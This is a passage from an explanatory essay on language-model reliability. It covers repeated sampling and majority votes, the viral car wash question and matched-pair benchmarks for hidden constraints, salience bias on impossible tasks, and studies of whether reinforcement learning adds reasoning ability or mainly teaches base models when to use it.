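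If the 80% is an average over all ten attempts, the 20% of answers that were wrong all came from the 27.1% of hypotheses with at least one mistake. The model must have been wrong about three quarters of the time on those hypotheses, so the majority answer would usually have been wrong too. This seems to be because the model leans strongly towards answering "true", since it correctly identified only 16.4% of the unsupported hypotheses. These aren't easy questions, and the researchers acknowledge that a published finding isn't always correct. But the example shows that asking the same model again does little to correct mistakes caused by a consistent bias.

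Some systematic mistakes can be fixed by asking a question in several different wordings and taking the majority answer. Suppose a model always answers five out of seven wordings of a question correctly and always fails the other two. Repeating one of the two bad wordings gives a wrong answer every time. But any five of the seven wordings include at least three good ones, so a majority vote across five different wordings is always correct.

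A majority vote across wordings only helps when most of them work. Faghih and colleagues found that for the median model, the test's own wording gave the opposite result from most of the alternatives on 15.3% of TruthfulQA questions and 11.3% of MMLU questions. A vote would correct the cases where the original wording failed and most others succeeded, but it could replace a correct answer with a wrong one where the original was one of the few that worked. Voting also multiplies the cost, so a company that sets a low default effort to save money is unlikely to pay for five attempts at every question.

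Taking a majority vote across different wordings of a question won't help much with images either if the model misreads the same part of the picture each time. Voting would fix most of Astra's remaining failures if they fall on only one of the four versions in each family, but hardly any if they are spread over all four.

### When one answer leads to the next

Consistency matters most when a model has to get many steps right in a row, as an agent does when it looks up a record, compares two dates and then changes a booking. Rojas points out that a model with 96% to 98% accuracy on single attempts can fail most tasks with many steps. A model that gets each step right 97% of the time would fail more than half of 23-step tasks if its mistakes were independent and it had no way to correct them.

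Both assumptions are questionable. An agent will do much better if it mainly meets kinds of questions it never fails, and much worse if it keeps meeting a kind it always fails. Many agents can also notice that a step has failed and try again. Kelly and colleagues restricted the exam to single questions so that the scores would reflect the model and not its tools or surrounding software. The scores therefore don't translate directly into success rates for agents.

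Retries help only if something can detect the mistake. Faghih and colleagues recommend judging a model by its chance of at least one success if a test, a checking program or a person will easily catch its failures, and by its chance of succeeding every time if nothing will. In their example, from a benchmark that requires models to call software tools correctly, GPT-5.4 mini and the much smaller Qwen3 1.7B had nearly the same average score. GPT-5.4 mini was 9.6 points more likely to succeed on all five wordings of a task, but 6.8 points less likely to succeed on at least one. With a good check, the smaller model can therefore complete more of the tasks, though it needs an average of 1.92 attempts for each one it can solve, compared with 1.50 for GPT-5.4 mini.

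Retries are poorly suited to easy questions because people seldom check the answers. A programmer who asks for a difficult piece of code will run it, but someone who asks which of two trains leaves first will probably go to the station without checking.

### What would show the gap closing

A rise in scores on Humanity's First Exam would be a good sign, particularly on the 432 of its 544 prompts that Google DeepMind keeps private so that companies can't train their models on them. But it would not be enough on its own. Even if a model answered all 136 families of prompts perfectly, we could only be 95% confident that it fails fewer than about 2.2% of similar families.

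Later versions of the exam may also be hard to compare with this one. Google DeepMind is running a competition until 15 December 2026, with $50,000 in prizes, for everyday questions that current models still get wrong. These questions will help find faults, but they could lower scores on the next version even if the models have improved. Measuring progress will require testing new models on the old exam as well.

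Questions that nobody had selected for their difficulty to models would provide more convincing evidence. Researchers could draw them at random from the questions a particular group of people ask, keep the original wording, and report the results for text and images separately. If a model on its default settings answered correctly all 16 times for each of about 300 families, researchers could be 95% confident that it fails fewer than 1% of such families. If the model needed high effort to reach that result and fell well short of it by default, it would have the ability but not use it dependably.

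## The car wash question and what a correct answer shows

A model can answer a question correctly every time without reasoning its way to the answer, and it can answer wrongly despite having all the necessary knowledge. The question of whether to walk or drive to a car wash has become the standard example of both problems. It is short and has a single catch, so researchers can change one part at a time and see how each change affects the answer.

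### How the question spread

In February 2026, a Mastodon user called Kévin asked four chat assistants, "I want to wash my car. The car wash is 50 meters away ..." *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (Jo, 2026) reports that ChatGPT, Claude, Perplexity and Mistral's assistant all recommended walking. The right answer is to drive, because the car has to be at the car wash. The post drew 943 comments on Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers.

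Within days, Opper, a company that offers access to many models through one service, put the question to 53 of them. Wunderlich's *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models* reports that each model had to choose "walk" or "drive" and give its reasoning. On a single attempt, 11 models chose driving. Opper then asked every model ten more times. Five were right every time, 15 some of the time, and 33 never. The five were Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash, Grok-4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite. GPT-5 was right seven times out of ten, but the newer GPT-5.2 was always wrong.

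Opper also arranged for 10,000 people to answer the question, and 71.5% of them chose driving. Wunderlich concludes that GPT-5 was about as reliable as the average person. But each person answered only once, so the poll doesn't show how consistent any one person would be.

In IBM's *The viral “car wash” LLM challenge doesn’t mean what you think*, the IBM scientist Chris Hay said that the models that failed were typically small or had their thinking mode switched off. Opper's results partly support this. Grok 4.1 was right eight times out of ten with reasoning and never without it. But Kimi K2 Thinking, a reasoning model, was right only twice, and Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite had a perfect score despite being small. Hay's colleague Marina Danilevsky added that the question no longer works as a test because models have since learned the answer from online discussions. A newer model may therefore recommend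 driving because the answer was in its training data.

### Right answers for the wrong reason

Perplexity's Sonar was one of the 11 models that recommended driving on the first attempt. The reason it gave was that walking burns calories, producing food to replace them takes energy, and walking 50 metres therefore pollutes more than driving. In all ten repeats, it gave the same argument but recommended walking. One response from Claude Sonnet 4.5 included a relevant reason to drive, that it might make sense if the car had to go through the wash, but still recommended walking.

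If we count only correct answers, Sonar gets credit for its first response and Sonnet gets none, although only Sonnet mentioned the consideration that settles the question. Reading the reasoning helps in cases as odd as these two, but it helps less when a model gives a plausible reason or none, and it doesn't scale to thousands of responses. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to learn more from the answers themselves, by changing either the instructions or the question.

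### Getting the model to state the task first

Jo wanted to know which instructions would fix the mistake. The experiments used Claude Sonnet 4.5, a distance of 100 metres and 20 trials per condition.

| Instructions before the question | Recommended driving |
|---|---|
| None | 0 of 20 |
| A role (an expert adviser) | 0 of 20 |
| The role, plus facts about the user and her car | 6 of 20 |
| The role, plus STAR | 17 of 20 |
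| The role, STAR and the facts | 19 of 20 |
| All of these, plus background notes about the user | 20 of 20 |

STAR stands for situation, task, action and result, a common formula for answering questions in job interviews. Here it required the model to write down the situation and the goal before recommending anything. The facts about the user included that her Honda Civic was parked in her driveway.

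This is good evidence of an unused ability. The STAR instructions don't mention cars or travel, so the model had to supply the missing requirement itself. The facts about the parked car were more directly relevant but helped much less. In all 17 correct responses with STAR alone, the model described the task as getting the car to the car wash, while in the three wrong ones it described the task as getting the person there. When Jo challenged the wrong answers by asking how the car would get washed if the user walked, Sonnet corrected at least 95% of the mistakes it had made without STAR. Jo acknowledges that this question nearly gives away the answer, but the corrections confirm that Sonnet had learned that a car has to be present to be washed.

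The general objection that a prompt may supply the reasoning still has some merit, because an instruction to state the goal first is unusually well suited to a question whose answer depends on the goal.

In a follow-up, *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026), Jo gave the same short STAR instructions to the newer Claude Sonnet 4.6 with extended thinking off. The model recommended driving in all 20 trials, and in all 100 trials of a second run. Jo also put STAR inside the prompt of a real product, an interview coach with more than 60 lines of instructions. With that prompt, Sonnet 4.6 recommended driving in none of 20 trials for one user profile and in six trials for another.

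Jo attributes the drop to instructions such as "Lead with specifics", which encourage the model to answer before it reasons. In a separate trial with the coaching app, the response opened with "Short answer: Walk", worked through the STAR steps, noted that the car had to be driven there, and ended by recommending driving. That fits the explanation well. However, the long prompt differs from the short one in many other ways, including its length, a word limit and a persona, and Jo didn't test removing only the instruction to lead with specifics.

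These are small studies of one question, on models from one company. With 17 successes in 20 trials, the true success rate could plausibly be from about 62% to 97%. The follow-up didn't test Sonnet 4.6 without any instructions, so we can't tell how much of the model's perfect score was due to STAR.

A more basic problem is that the right answer was to drive in every trial. If STAR made Sonnet more likely to recommend driving whatever the errand, the results would look the same.

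### Taking the constraint away

*The Model Says Walk* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem with a second question, where walking is the right answer. Suppose the user wants to buy a gift card at the car wash. The car doesn't need to be there, so a model that understood the original question should now recommend walking, but one that has only learned that driving is the safe answer will still recommend driving.

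They call an unstated requirement, like the car's presence, a hidden constraint. The constrained option is the one the constraint requires, here driving. Their method applies half of Harding and Sharadin's test for whether a model is trying to do something, which is that the model's output should change when the input changes in a way that matters.

In the first of three studies, Li and colleagues measured how strongly seven open models favoured "walk" over "drive" for trips to a car wash and to a coffee shop, at 14 distances from 10 metres to 100 kilometres. Distance should matter only for the coffee shop. If the constraint determined a model's answer, the model would favour driving to the car wash equally strongly at every distance.

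In every model, the car wash curve had nearly the same shape as the coffee curve but was lower by a roughly constant amount (the correlations between the two ranged from 0.80 to 0.97). No model produced a flat line. The constraint made driving more likely at every distance, but the models still favoured walking when the car wash was close. Errands to a petrol station and a tyre shop gave similar results.

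The measure is the logarithm of the odds of "walk" against "drive", which we can convert back into odds for four of the models.

| | Coffee shop, 10 m away | Car wash, 10 m away | Shortest tested distance at which driving to the car wash is favoured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 4,400 to 1 for walking | 130 to 1 for walking | 2 km |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 450 to 1 for walking | 11 to 1 for walking | 1 km |
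| GPT-OSS-20B | 100 to 1 for walking | 15 to 1 for walking | 3 km |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 2.5 to 1 for walking | 8 to 1 for driving | 10 m |

GPT-OSS-120B was the only one of the seven models to favour driving at the standard question's distance of 100 metres. Yet the constraint had less effect on it than on some models that failed. At 10 metres, the constraint changed GPT-OSS-120B's odds by a factor of about 20, compared with about 33 for Qwen3-32B and 40 for Qwen3.5-27B. GPT-OSS-120B got the question right because it had little preference for walking, even to fetch a coffee from 10 metres away. Its success was also fragile, as it recommended driving only once in ten attempts in Opper's test, which required it to give its reasoning in a different format.

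The evidence against the six failing models is that a short distance was enough to reverse their answer. A slope alone wouldn't show that a model is reasoning badly, because a model could recommend driving to the car wash at every distance and be more certain of it at 100 kilometres, where even someone who had forgotten about the car would drive. In a similar experiment that varied the price at a cheaper shop that couldn't do the job, five of six models chose correctly at every price, although their curves still sloped.

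The sweep also measures only a model's immediate preference. Li and colleagues read the odds directly after a marker for the final answer, before the models had written anything, so the results don't show whether a chain of thought would flatten the curve.

### Which constraints models miss

The second study covers many more situations, but with less control. The Heuristic Override Benchmark (HOB) has 500 prompts in which a tempting feature, such as a short distance, a low price or a quick method, may conflict with a hidden constraint. The constraints are of five kinds: something has to be present at the destination, the chosen means cannot do the job, a precondition is not met, the business does not offer the service, or a necessary step or opening time interferes with the plan. Li and colleagues gave each prompt ten times to each of 14 models.

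When a constraint applied, the models chose correctly 84.2% of the time on average. They did worst on constraints of the car wash type, at 61.5%, while accuracy on the other four types ranged from 81.7% to 93.3%. On 19 scenarios that varied the strength of the misleading cue across three levels, accuracy rose from 70.0% with the strongest cue to 84.3% with the weakest.

HOB includes versions without the constraint, but most of them change too many other details. The gift card version of the car wash prompt, for instance, also replaces a road trip with a friend's birthday. Only four of 100 pairs the researchers checked were close enough in wording to count as matched.

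### One hundred matched pairs

For the third study, Li and colleagues built CORE-100, a set of 100 pairs of scenarios. The two versions in each pair differ by a small edit that reverses the right answer. In one pair, the edit replaces a couch with a lamp, which someone could carry on foot. Five people judged each version, and a pair qualified only if at least four of them agreed on the better action in both versions. Two further checkers had to agree that nothing else important had changed. HOB's main car wash scenario apparently isn't in the set, because its identifier is on the list of candidates that failed validation even after a rewrite.

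The researchers gave every version to ten models seven times. They then calculated each model's selectivity:

S = P(constrained option when the constraint holds) − P(constrained option when it doesn't)

GPT-5.4 picked the constrained option 92% of the time when the constraint held and 31% of the time when it didn't, so its selectivity is 0.92 − 0.31, or 0.61. A perfect score is 1. A model that ignored the constraint would score 0, whether it always chose driving, always chose walking or chose at random.

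| | Constrained option when the constraint holds | Constrained option when it doesn't | Selectivity | Average accuracy on both versions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 99% | 12% | 0.876 | 93.8% |
| Human raters | 96% | 10% | 0.867 | 93.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 18% | 0.816 | 90.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 92% | 31% | 0.610 | 80.5% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 80% | 39% | 0.410 | 70.5% |
| A model that always picks the constrained option | 100% | 100% | 0 | 50% |

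DeepSeek V4 Pro was the only model to score above the human raters, and the difference is well within the margin of error. The human figure also overestimates how well people in general would do, because the same ratings decided which scenarios entered the set. If at least four of five raters must agree on both versions, the human selectivity can't fall below 0.6. In Opper's poll, 71.5% of people chose driving, which is less than four in five.

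### Why ordinary accuracy flatters every model

An ordinary test of hidden constraints contains only questions in which the constraint holds, so it reports just the first column of figures in the table. On such a test, a model that always picks the constrained option looks perfect. Li and colleagues show exactly how much this overstates a model's accuracy on both versions:

overstatement = ½ × (rate of applying absent constraints − rate of missing real ones)

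GPT-5.4 missed real constraints 8.4% of the time and applied absent ones 30.6% of the time. Ordinary accuracy counts only the first kind of error, so it overstates the model's performance by half the difference between the two rates, or 11.1 points. It would understate the performance of a model that missed real constraints more often than it applied absent ones, but all ten models made the second mistake more often, so it overstated performance for all of them. It also changed their ranking. Claude Opus 4.6 ranked first by ordinary accuracy because it never missed a real constraint, but it ranked fourth when the versions without the constraint were also counted.

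Judged by its most frequent answer to each version, GPT-5.4 got both versions right in 63 of the 100 pairs. In 29 it picked the constrained option both times, and in eight it missed the constraint both times. An ordinary test would therefore credit it with 92 correct answers, of which 29 didn't depend on the constraint. Li and colleagues call these right answers for the wrong reason. They mean only that the model gives the same answer after the constraint is removed, and they make no claim about what it computes internally.

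There may have been good reasons for some of the 29. A model could correctly infer that a couch is too heavy to carry and then wrongly infer that a lamp is too awkward. It might also choose the cautious answer because driving 50 metres unnecessarily is a smaller mistake than arriving at a car wash without a car. Such reasons are harder to detect because the models had to pick one option. The human raters could answer "both" or "depends", and in an ordinary conversation the models could have explained what the answer depended on.

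The models' main problem with the car wash type was still missing a constraint. In the 16 scenarios where something had to be present, they picked the constrained option 73% of the time, compared with at least 92% for each of the other types. GPT-5.4 picked it only 47% of the time in these scenarios, but 100% of the time in all the others. When the user asked whether to walk or drive across the street to have new tyres fitted, the models recommended driving only 46% of the time on average. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro got every scenario of this type right.

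### A prompt that seemed to work

Jo's results suggest that a prompt can bring out the missing step. Li and colleagues tried a similar prompt that told models to list, before answering, the conditions required to accomplish the goal. On HOB, this raised the share of prompts that GPT-5.4 answered correctly all ten times from 65.8% to 74.8%. On CORE-100, GPT-5.4's selectivity fell by 0.044.

The loss came from the half of the matched pairs in which the constraint was absent. GPT-5.4 picked the constrained option 4.9 points more often than before in those cases, compared with only 0.4 points more often when the constraint held. Listing conditions apparently led it to find requirements that weren't there. An ordinary test would have missed this loss because it would have included only cases where the constraint held.

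That doesn't explain the 9 points on HOB, where GPT-5.4 improved both with and without the constraint. Li and colleagues can't say which difference between the two tests is responsible. The grading is one possible cause. On HOB, the judge was a language model that had been told about the constraint. When they gave a similar judge the same information on CORE-100, it marked 95 of 96 correct answers to the versions without the constraint as wrong. With neutral instructions, the judge made no mistakes.

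HOB's overall score can also hide the effect of an instruction. The same instruction raised Llama 4 Scout's overall score by 6.6 points, but the whole gain came from prompts without a constraint. On prompts with a constraint, which the instruction was meant to help with, its score fell from 66.9% to 57.0%.

The researchers tested three such prompts on four models. Only one of the 12 combinations clearly improved selectivity, by 0.041, when DeepSeek R1 first broke the goal into steps. These results may not count against Jo's STAR method, which works in much the same way, because CORE-100 requires the answer on the first line of the response. A model that hasn't reasoned before that line can't list conditions first without breaking the format. Jo blames a similar conflict for the failures inside the long prompt. DeepSeek R1 always writes a chain of thought before its response, so it could follow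 the instruction and keep the format. The small effects on some of the other models may therefore reflect the format more than their ability.

### What the pairs mean for the three views

The view that models can reason but often don't takes their successes as evidence of the ability, and the matched pairs show that success on one version of a question can be very weak evidence. Even so, the selectivity scores are far above zero. Llama 4 Scout, the weakest of the ten, still picked the constrained option about twice as often when the constraint held as when it didn't. In a further version of the scenarios, Li and colleagues stated the constraint outright, for example by adding that the couch was far too heavy to carry. Llama 4 Scout then chose correctly 97% of the time, up from 80%. An irrelevant clause of similar length, about the colour of the couch's cover, made almost no difference. The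 models can evidently use a constraint once it is in the text, but they often fail to bring it up themselves.

Critics who think the ability is missing can reply that recalling the relevant fact unprompted is the hard part. A person who has to be told that a couch is heavy before deciding not to carry it home lacks something important. The distance sweep also looks more like weighing cues against each other than applying a rule, and the mistakes on CORE-100 were seldom random. GPT-5.4 was right about 87% of the time across all versions of the scenarios, and it was right all seven times on 85% of them. If its mistakes had been spread evenly, the second figure would have been about 38% (0.87^7). But GPT-5.4 handled four of the five types of constraint perfectly when they applied, so if it lacks an ability, the gap is narrow and concerns where things need to be.

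The results only partly support the view that models choose badly when to reason. The car wash question looks trivial, so a system that saves effort on easy questions will tend to answer it at once, as this view predicts. But thinking more about hidden requirements can also make answers worse. When a prompt told models to imagine that the most prominent object or place in the scenario was unavailable, DeepSeek R1 applied nonexistent constraints 31 points more often and did no better on real ones. Similarly, longer reasoning on the fruit questions led models to return to irrelevant numbers.

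Measuring selectivity at different levels of reasoning effort would be the decisive test of all three views, but Li and colleagues used only the default settings. High effort made GPT-5.4 almost perfect on Jiang and Zhai's lines of up to 1,024 people, where every fact it needed was in the prompt. High effort may help less when the model has to think of the crucial fact itself. If it raised GPT-5.4's 47% on the car wash type and also lowered its 31% on absent constraints, that would be strong evidence of an unused ability. If both figures rose, the extra reasoning would only have made the model more cautious.

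### Salience bias

Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026) argue in *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* that the car wash mistake is part of a wider pattern they call salience bias. Prominent details, especially numbers, lead a model to start calculating and overlook something that makes the task impossible. Their SaliTrap benchmark, from July 2026, has 1,145 prompts that ask for help with impossible plans, such as carrying water in a slotted spoon, filling up an electric car at a petrol station or paying with a photograph of banknotes. The model should point out the problem instead of producing a plan.

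The best of 12 models, Claude Opus 4.7, did this 54.8% of the time. GPT-5.5 did it 45.5% of the time, and eight models did it less than 30% of the time. Models did worse on prompts that contained more numbers. The researchers repeatedly rewrote the prompts and kept versions that a strong model had failed, so these figures don't estimate how often models make such mistakes in everyday use.

In many wrong responses, the model recognised the problem and helped with the plan anyway. Wu and colleagues took these cases from four models and asked again in other ways. When they removed the task and asked only about the relevant fact, or pointed out the problem, each model gave a sound answer in over 90% of its cases. A gentler hint to check whether the plan was feasible worked as well for only two of the four models.

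They conclude that salience bias comes from models suppressing what they know rather than lacking the knowledge. But they retested only the responses in which the model had already noticed the problem, so it isn't surprising that the model turned out to know about it. For DeepSeek-R1, these made up 16.1% of all responses. They classed another 59.7% as hard failures, in which the model carried out the task without questioning it, and the retest doesn't show what the model knew in those cases.

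Two models avoided many more of the traps when they were also instructed to check first whether the task was possible. This is promising, but every task in SaliTrap is impossible, so a model that objected to everything would get a perfect score. We would need matched prompts with feasible tasks, such as carrying water in an ordinary spoon, to know whether the instruction helped the models tell possible tasks from impossible ones or just made them object more often.

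DeepSeek V4 Pro's results show how much the form of the test matters. It had the highest selectivity on CORE-100, where it chose between two options in the prompt, but it avoided only 14.4% of the traps in SaliTrap, where it had to reject the request. A model that chooses well between walking and driving evidently may not tell a user when neither will work.

Neither benchmark includes the leading models of late 2026. Kelly and colleagues tested several of those, but the four versions of each question in their exam share the same logic. A perfect score would show that a model answers correctly when a question is reworded, but not that it would stop recommending driving if the user only wanted a gift card.

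## Whether training adds reasoning ability or teaches when to use it

More training might fix mistakes like the one about the car wash, but how much it would take depends on what training does. If a base model already has a reasoning model's abilities, the extra training mainly teaches it when to use them, and some practice on everyday questions might be enough. If training adds the abilities themselves, developers may have to find and teach each missing one.

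Developers turn base models into reasoning models mainly by reinforcement learning (RL) and distillation. In RL on checkable answers, the model attempts each problem several times without seeing a solution, and a program checks its final answers. Training then makes the model more likely to write what it wrote in the successful attempts and less likely to write what it wrote in the others. In distillation, the model learns to predict, token by token, solutions written by a stronger reasoning model, so it can pick up methods it would never have tried on its own.

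### A base model steered by a reasoning model

Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2026), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, tried to rebuild the difference between a base model and the reasoning model made from it. They first recorded the reasoning model's internal activity while it worked on problems, and averaged it over each sentence. A small network then sorted the sentences into between 5 and 15 kinds, depending on the model. One kind might check an intermediate result, and another might set a subgoal. When they retrained the network for one model from five random starting points, about 93% of the kinds matched between runs, so the sorting isn't arbitrary.

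Next, they looked for a direction in the base model for each kind of sentence. A direction is a list of numbers that, when added to the model's internal activity, pushes it towards writing that kind of sentence. To find these directions, they ran the base model over the reasoning model's text and found where the two models predicted different next tokens. They then adjusted the directions until the base model was more likely to produce the reasoning model's token.

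Finally, they combined the two models into a hybrid. Both models read the problem and the text so far. If they agree on the next token, the hybrid writes it. If they disagree, the reasoning model's activity determines which kind of sentence is due, the software adds the matching direction to the base model, and the base model chooses the token. The measure of success is the share of the gap that the hybrid recovers:

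recovery = (hybrid's accuracy − base model's accuracy) ÷ (reasoning model's accuracy − base model's accuracy)

For four models trained by RL, the hybrids recovered an average of about 76% of the gap while steering only 5% to 12% of the tokens. The published average recovery for distilled models is 11%. That figure seems to include QwQ-32B, which had both kinds of training, because the four purely distilled models average about 8%. The table shows some of the scores on MATH500, a set of competition problems.

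| Reasoning model | Training | Base model | Hybrid | Reasoning model | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-Reasoner-Zero 1.5B | RL | 39.1% | 55.2% | 58.6% | 83% |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero 7B | RL | 63.9% | 75.7% | 87.6% | 50% |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero 32B | RL | 61.1% | 81.8% | 95.8% | 60% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill 32B | Distillation | 61.0% | 66.4% | 97.5% | 15% |
| QwQ-32B | Both | 60.9% | 66.3% | 98.3% | 14% |

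The last three models provide the cleanest comparison because they all started from Qwen2.5-32B and ended with similar scores. Steering moved the base model much further towards the RL model than towards the other two. Venhoff and colleagues conclude that RL mainly teaches a model when to use mechanisms it already has, while distillation also changes the mechanisms. They acknowledge that the low figures for distillation could instead mean that their search missed the right directions.

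The smallest models and the school problems in GSM8K also raise the 76% average considerably. For the 7B and 32B models trained by RL, the hybrids recovered only 49% to 60% of the gain from RL on the two sets of competition problems, leaving about half of it unexplained. The study covers only mathematics and models of up to 32 billion parameters, so it provides no direct evidence about everyday questions or the leading models of 2026.

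### How much help does the reasoning model give?

The hybrid consults the reasoning model at every token, which raises the same worry as a prompt that supplies part of the solution. Venhoff and colleagues ran controls on two of the RL-trained pairs. The full hybrid recovered about 77% of the gap for these pairs, while steering towards a randomly chosen kind of sentence recovered 20% to 28%. Steering in random directions made the hybrid worse than the base model. Steering at random positions made the smaller hybrid slightly worse than its base model and recovered 28% of the gap for the larger one. These results rule out that any steering would have helped, or that only its strength mattered.

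The controls don't rule out that the reasoning model does some of the reasoning. It processes every line of working, and its disagreement with the base model may often be a sign that the base model is about to go wrong. Intervening at those points could help the base model with the maths, even if the reasoning model never supplies a correct figure. Venhoff and colleagues argue that so few interventions can't carry enough information to dictate the answers. But a choice among 15 kinds of sentence can carry almost 4 bits, so 30 choices could carry over 100, and a three-digit answer needs only about 10. Nothing suggests that the hybrid passes on answers this way, but the small number of interventions doesn't exclude it. A stricter control would use only the base model's activity to decide when to steer.

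Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, studied when to intervene in a model's output separately from what to insert. They used a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model, a version of it trained with reinforcement learning (RL), and 120 problems from the AIME, an American school maths competition. Wherever the two models' most likely next tokens differed, their program used the RL model's token. The base model wrote everything else. Only about 4% of the tokens came from the RL model, but they recovered 90.5% of the gain from RL.

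| Condition | Accuracy on one attempt |
|---|---|
| Base model | 10.0% |
| Base model, made to start with "Alright" | 13.2% |
| The same, with the base model's own favourite token at each disagreement | 14.7% |
| The RL model's favourite token at each disagreement | 18.4% |
| RL model | 19.3% |
| Base model, with "Wait" inserted by a fixed rule | 4.5% |

Every response with borrowed tokens also began with "Alright", the RL model's usual opening. Beyond the effect of that opening, using the base model's own top-ranked token at the points of disagreement added only 1.5 points, which is within the variation between repeated runs of the same model. Using the RL model's tokens at those points added another 3.7 points, so the choice of token mattered as well as its position.

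The result for "Wait" seems to contradict Tsui, who found that the same word led models to correct most of their planted mistakes, but the two tests inserted it in different places. Tsui added it straight after a mistake, while the fixed rule inserted it whenever the base model started a new heading after a formula, whether or not anything was wrong. The RL model writes "Wait" about six times per response without harm. Zhang and colleagues suggest that RL may make a model better at detecting when its reasoning has gone wrong. If so, "learning when" is accurate, but it means learning to recognise mistakes, which is closer to an ability than to a habit.

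### Why the base model can win with enough attempts

Researchers can also look for new ability by giving a base model and its RL-trained version many attempts at each problem. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) did this with problems in maths, programming and visual reasoning. The RL models did better on a single attempt, but the base models caught up and then overtook them as the number of attempts rose into the tens or hundreds. With 128 attempts on Minerva, a set with many physics problems, a 32-billion-parameter base model led its RL version by about 9 points.

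An invented example shows how this can happen. On a test of 100 problems, the base model has a 40% chance of solving each of the first 50 in a single attempt and a 2% chance of solving each of the other 50. RL raises the chance to 90% on the first 50 and to 10% on 25 of the others, but lowers it to zero on the remaining 25. The table gives the chance of at least one success in k attempts (pass@k), averaged over all 100 problems.

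| | k = 1 | k = 16 | k = 64 | k = 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 21% | 64% | 86% | 99.7% |
| After RL | 47.5% | 70% | 75% | 75% |

Training more than doubled the score on a single attempt. But with 64 attempts the base model scores higher, because it still has a small chance of solving the 25 problems that the trained model no longer can.

Studies from 2026 mostly find that RL improves results on a single attempt, but that this advantage disappears over many attempts. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, RL gave a lead of 9.5 points on one attempt and no lead at 256 attempts. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports a very small test on a 14-billion-parameter model, in which RL added 2.1 points on one attempt but the base model solved more problems within 64. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 school problems that a small base model got wrong when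 it always chose its most likely token, but got right after RL. With random sampling, the base model solved all 29 within 64 attempts, and 23.5% of its individual attempts were correct, so these solutions were not very rare even before RL.

Yue and colleagues found that RL models solved almost no problems on the 2024 AIME that their base models couldn't. But a distilled model outperformed its base model no matter how many attempts each was given. These results agree with the steering experiments, which used a completely different method.

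Yue and colleagues conclude that RL makes a model more efficient at finding solutions but adds no fundamentally new reasoning. Whether RL adds ability depends on how reliably a model must succeed before we say it has the ability. If training raises a model's success rate on a problem from 0.5% to 90%, the model has gained an ability it lacked for practical purposes. The crossing curves mainly show that RL builds on successes the base model could already reach by chance.

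### Getting the same result without training

If RL only makes a model's likely answers more likely, changing how we sample its answers should have the same effect. Karan and Du (2025) tried this in *Reasoning with Sampling* by raising the probability of each complete answer to a power, which makes likely answers even more likely relative to the rest.

This differs from favouring the more likely token at each step. Suppose a model can start with opening A, which leads to one solution with a probability of 44%, or opening B, which leads to two solutions with a probability of 28% each. Opening B is more likely at the first step, at 56% against 44%. Squaring the probabilities of the complete solutions reverses the order, giving 0.194 for A and 0.157 (two times 0.078) for B. The method therefore favours openings that lead to one very likely solution over openings that lead to several less likely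 ones.

Nobody can compute the probability of every possible answer, so Karan and Du use an approximation. Their program writes part of an answer, picks a random point in it and rewrites everything from there. It keeps the old or the new version by a rule that favours the one the model gives a higher probability, and repeats this many times. The method needs no training and never checks whether an answer is right. Karan and Du report that base models using it almost matched their RL versions on MATH500 and did better on some programming problems. A faster method with the same aim, *Power-SMC* (2026), did at least as well in 13 of 16 combinations of model and test.

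The result doesn't carry over to harder problems. Zhang and colleagues used Karan and Du's method with three base models on MATH500, where it improved accuracy by 2 to 4 points but recovered only 18% to 27% of the gain from RL. On the AIME it gave no consistent improvement over ordinary sampling, and the share of responses that never reached an answer rose from 12% to 22%. The 8,192-token length limit may have hurt the method's results, but an RL model under the same limit did far better, so RL must do more than make already likely answers more likely.

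### Lucky answers

The main objection to counting successes over many attempts is that a model can guess the right answer without reasoning. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program that guessed at random would be right at least once in 1,024 attempts 64% of the time (1 − 0.999^1024). Base models give more varied answers than RL models, so they would benefit more from lucky guesses.

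*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) counted an attempt as successful only if both its reasoning and its final answer were correct. By this measure, a 32-billion-parameter RL model stayed clearly ahead of its base model on the 2024 and 2025 AIME, even at 1,024 attempts. The lead was less apparent on two easier sets of problems, which the base model solved within a few attempts, and the RL model did no better than the base model on Minerva.

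A small language model judged the reasoning, and its mistakes could bias the comparison in either direction. Accepting flawed arguments would help the base model, which produces more of them, while rejecting untidy but correct arguments would probably hurt it. Wen and colleagues had the small model judge each solution several times and checked some of the hardest cases by hand.

Yue and colleagues anticipated the objection. They read each model's solutions to the school problems it seldom got right, and found at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 problems with the base model and 23 of 25 with the RL model. On the AIME they could check only about half a dozen problems per model. Their better reply is that the curves also cross in programming, where a program that passes every test is very unlikely to be a lucky guess. Luck therefore explains some of the base models' success on the AIME,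 but not the whole pattern.

Wen and colleagues also explain how rewarding correct answers can improve a model's reasoning even when nobody checks the reasoning itself. Suppose correct reasoning leads to the right answer 90% of the time and flawed reasoning 20% of the time, and the model reasons correctly in 30% of its attempts. Its average success rate is then 41%. Attempts with correct reasoning succeed 49 percentage points more often than average, and those with flawed reasoning 21 points less often, so training that favours successful attempts also favours correct reasoning. This effect grows with the difference between the two success rates and disappears if they are equal.

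### Longer training

Another objection is that most of these experiments stopped training too early. Mingjie Liu and colleagues at NVIDIA developed ProRL, which trains a small model for much longer and on a wider range of tasks. According to the survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), ProRL extended what the model could solve on some difficult programming tasks and unfamiliar problems but plateaued on others.

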